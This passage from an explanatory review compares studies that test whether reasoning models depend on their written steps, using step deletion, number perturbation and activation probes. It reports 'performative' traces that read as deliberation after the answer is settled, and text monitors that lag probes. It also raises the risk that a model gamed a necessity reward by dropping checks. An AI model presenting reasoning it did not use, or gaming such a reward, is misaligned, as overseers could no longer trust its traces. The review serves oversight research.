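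When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the average trace on 100 film reviews grew from 12.3 steps to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A rubric that gives credit for justifying each step could therefore produce longer traces without making the model depend on them more.

Some of the high necessity figures may be measurement errors. A model that guessed at random on film reviews would match its original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time when shown a single step. Many of its replies may have contained no answer that the scoring program could read. If the program counted those as changed answers, they would raise necessity and lower sufficiency. The program had already misread Claude's answers on a news-classification task, and when the researchers corrected this, Claude's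 necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

Kimi's classification as scaffolding raises a similar doubt. Without written steps, its accuracy on film reviews was 3%, far below chance, and stricter answer formats lowered it to zero. The researchers conclude that Kimi can't answer without reasoning, but unreadable replies would also produce these scores.

They attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. However, two of the three models in their reinforcement-learning group are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained to imitate R1's output. They put Grok-4 in the opposite group, but its developer has not disclosed whether its reasoning mode was trained with reinforcement learning.

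### Two deletion studies that disagree

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues found that more than 90% of steps could be deleted one at a time without making a correct answer wrong. This held for all four models and both mathematics benchmarks they tested. Basu and Chakraborty report nearly the opposite for R1 distillations. Both studies used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

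| | Basu and Chakraborty | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| R1 models | Distillations with 32 and 70 billion parameters | R1 itself and a 7-billion-parameter distillation |
| Problems | 500 from GSM8K | 60 from GSM8K and 150 harder ones from MATH-500, each answered three times |
| Answers included | Right and wrong | Right only |
| What counts as a step | A sentence | A paragraph, or part of one that starts with a word such as "So" or "Wait" |
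| Who answers after the deletion | The same model, from the remaining steps | The same model, forced to stop thinking and answer within 64 tokens |
| Necessary steps on GSM8K | 91% and 93% | 0% and 4% |

The benchmark doesn't explain the gap, and neither does model size, because Zhai and colleagues tested one model that is larger than both distillations in the other study and one that is smaller. The difference in segmentation should have had the opposite effect, since deleting a sentence usually removes less than deleting a paragraph.

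The most likely explanation is that the teams obtained the new answer differently. Zhai and colleagues closed the model's thinking and supplied the opening of an answer box, so the model could do little except answer. Basu and Chakraborty took the last number in the reply, which might not have been the answer if a distilled model started reasoning again and ran out of space.

The single-step results support this explanation. The 32-billion-parameter distillation recovered its answer from one sentence 5.7% of the time. In the other study, the much smaller distillation answered correctly after the first step of its trace in at least half of cases. A first step can be a whole paragraph, but that can hardly explain such a large gap on easy problems. Running both procedures on the same traces would test the explanation directly.

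The low figures also have a weakness, because the end of a trace usually reveals the answer. On MATH-500, the last 5% of a trace was enough to recover the answer every time for QwQ-32B and at least 96% of the time for R1. If a researcher deletes an early calculation but keeps the ending, the model can copy the answer from there, even though it may have needed the calculation to work out the answer originally.

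Zhai and colleagues mainly tested steps by cutting off the end of the trace, which avoids this problem. On average, the last 78% of R1's steps on GSM8K and the last 69% on MATH-500 were unnecessary. In one algebra problem, the first of 86 steps was enough, and the rest contained rederivations of the result and doubts about what "log" meant. In a problem about converting between number bases, all 45 steps were necessary.

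The result also depends on which model answers from the shortened trace. On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B-Thinking did not need the last 91% of its own steps, but GPT-4o-mini, given the beginnings of the same traces, could do without only the last 31%. Much of what Qwen3 could skip was therefore useful to GPT-4o-mini, though GPT-4o-mini may just be worse at filling in the missing mathematics.

### Steps that matter together

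Deleting one step at a time can miss steps that matter as a group. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of steps that a model needed. They kept only mathematics problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning. They removed sentences that stated the answer or were enough on their own to produce it, and everything after the point where the model could already answer. Then they deleted further steps as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was plausible as the model's own writing.

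The best method left 18% to 31% of the steps in place, depending on the model and benchmark. So a model may need a substantial core of steps even where most steps can be removed individually.

The same study tested whether a judge can identify those steps by reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled steps as removable or important, with equal numbers of each. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on the activations were right about 80% of the time or more. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the labels came from a method that used the model's internal signals, though the team also ran a check with other labels. When Gemini chose the order of deletion, more steps remained than when steps were deleted in random order. A judge that is good at assessing an argument may therefore be poor at telling which parts of it the model needs.

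### Changing the numbers

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered steps instead of deleting them. They changed each number in a step by up to 3, then measured the model's confidence in its original final answer immediately after that step. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

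score = (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|) / 2

Suppose a model's confidence in its answer to the coat problem is 95% with the right tax figure and 90% with a wrong one. When the earlier steps are altered, its confidence falls to 60% and 20%, respectively. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.05 + 0.40) / 2, or 0.225. The second comparison can detect a step that the model would use if the others failed, which ordinary deletion misses.

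The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps mostly preserved its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

A low score can still be misleading, because the model may have processed the step, detected that the altered number was a mistake and ignored it. The test also measures confidence immediately after the step, so it can miss a definition that doesn't become useful until ten steps later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not capture every causal path.

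### When the answer becomes readable

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early a model's answer can be detected. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations, and they also made the model answer early. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the model had committed to.

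On the easier test, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could report a commitment. On the harder one, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where zero means they improved at the same pace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS, the two tests differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

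For one easy question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times. The researchers call such reasoning performative because the text reads like deliberation even though the model has already settled on an answer.

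But an answer that a probe can read early isn't always the final one. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe. If someone had stopped the trace before that step, the steps that corrected the mistake would have looked unnecessary.

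Signs of reconsideration were also more common when the model was uncertain. On the easier test, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of steps in the R1 traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the other traces. But the team found no consistent link between when a model wrote such a step and when the probe's prediction changed.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also distinguishes timing from cause. Its method measures whether the text keeps pace with the model's commitment to an answer, but the paper does not treat this as a measure of which steps caused the answer.

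### Removable steps can have content

Deleting an empty step should rarely change the answer. But an unchanged answer doesn't show that the deleted step was empty, because a model can often reach the same answer without a step that has plenty of content.

Some steps repeat information that is available elsewhere. In the cisplatin example, if you delete Claude's first step, the second still names the drug. Other steps are easy to recalculate, such as the 20% tax on €80. A correct check can also be removed without changing the answer if the first calculation was right. In one trace from Zhao and colleagues, a model finds the side of an octagon to be about 4.142 inches, recalculates it to more decimal places and confirms 4.14. Every sentence of the check scores below 0.005, yet the check is specific and could have exposed an error. Most of the low-scoring steps in that study were calculations.

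Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain very low necessity. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 routes. This is mistaken because 1/k is only a maximum, and 0.1% is also below the 50% limit for two routes. Suppose a trace solves the coat problem once in euros and once as 100 × 0.8 × 1.2. Deleting any one step leaves a complete solution, so two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero.

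Their own experiment shows that necessity depends on how much the steps have to resolve, so the same model's steps can look decorative on one question and useful on another. They wrote some reviews with a single clue to the reviewer's opinion and others with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. The necessity of Claude's steps was 3% with a single clue and 35% with conflicting clues.

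An empty step can also appear necessary. If a model's top answers are almost equally likely, any change to the prompt may change which one it gives, even deleting "There are several factors to weigh". Researchers can estimate how often this happens by deleting sentences they already know to be empty.

### What the tests can add to a rubric

These tests are most useful as a separate measurement on a sample of traces. If traces score well on the rubric but the model's answers rarely depend on them, the scores measure the quality of explanations. Readers may still find those explanations valuable, but they are not a reliable guide to how the model reached its answers or what it would do in another case.

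The tests are less reliable for judging an individual trace. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful to the model's reasoning, then compared 11 methods of detecting the unfaithful ones. Deleting steps scored between 13 and 67 out of 100 on F1, depending on the model and subject, while random labelling scored between 10 and 47. Adding mistakes worked best in mathematics, where later steps depend closely on earlier ones. Language-model judges usually did better than either method. But the experts also worked from the text, so they could have labelled a convincing trace faithful even if the model never used it. The benchmark therefore favours methods that read the text over methods that test dependence.

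Adding step necessity to a training reward would be risky, because a model could increase its reward by dropping useful checks or by changing its answer whenever a step was missing. Basu and Chakraborty trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of this kind on 200 problems, but they did not report whether the model's step necessity rose.

The cost of testing a trace depends mainly on its length. Basu and Chakraborty's procedure needs 2n + 3 queries for an n-step trace: one to delete each step, one to show each step alone, and three to shuffle the steps. A six-step trace takes 15 queries, and a 62-step trace, about the average for Qwen3 on MATH-500, takes 127. They put the cost at $1 to $2 per model for each task, with several hundred mostly short traces. Probes need access to the activations, which companies rarely provide for their proprietary models. If a company releases only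 a summary of the trace, deleting sentences from it tests the summary and not the trace itself.

All of these tests also need a final answer that a program can compare before and after the change. Rubrics are most useful where no such answer exists. In the climbing case, a researcher could delete the step about Alex's confusion and see whether the model still recommends turning back. If it did but gave different reasons, someone would have to decide whether its answer had changed.
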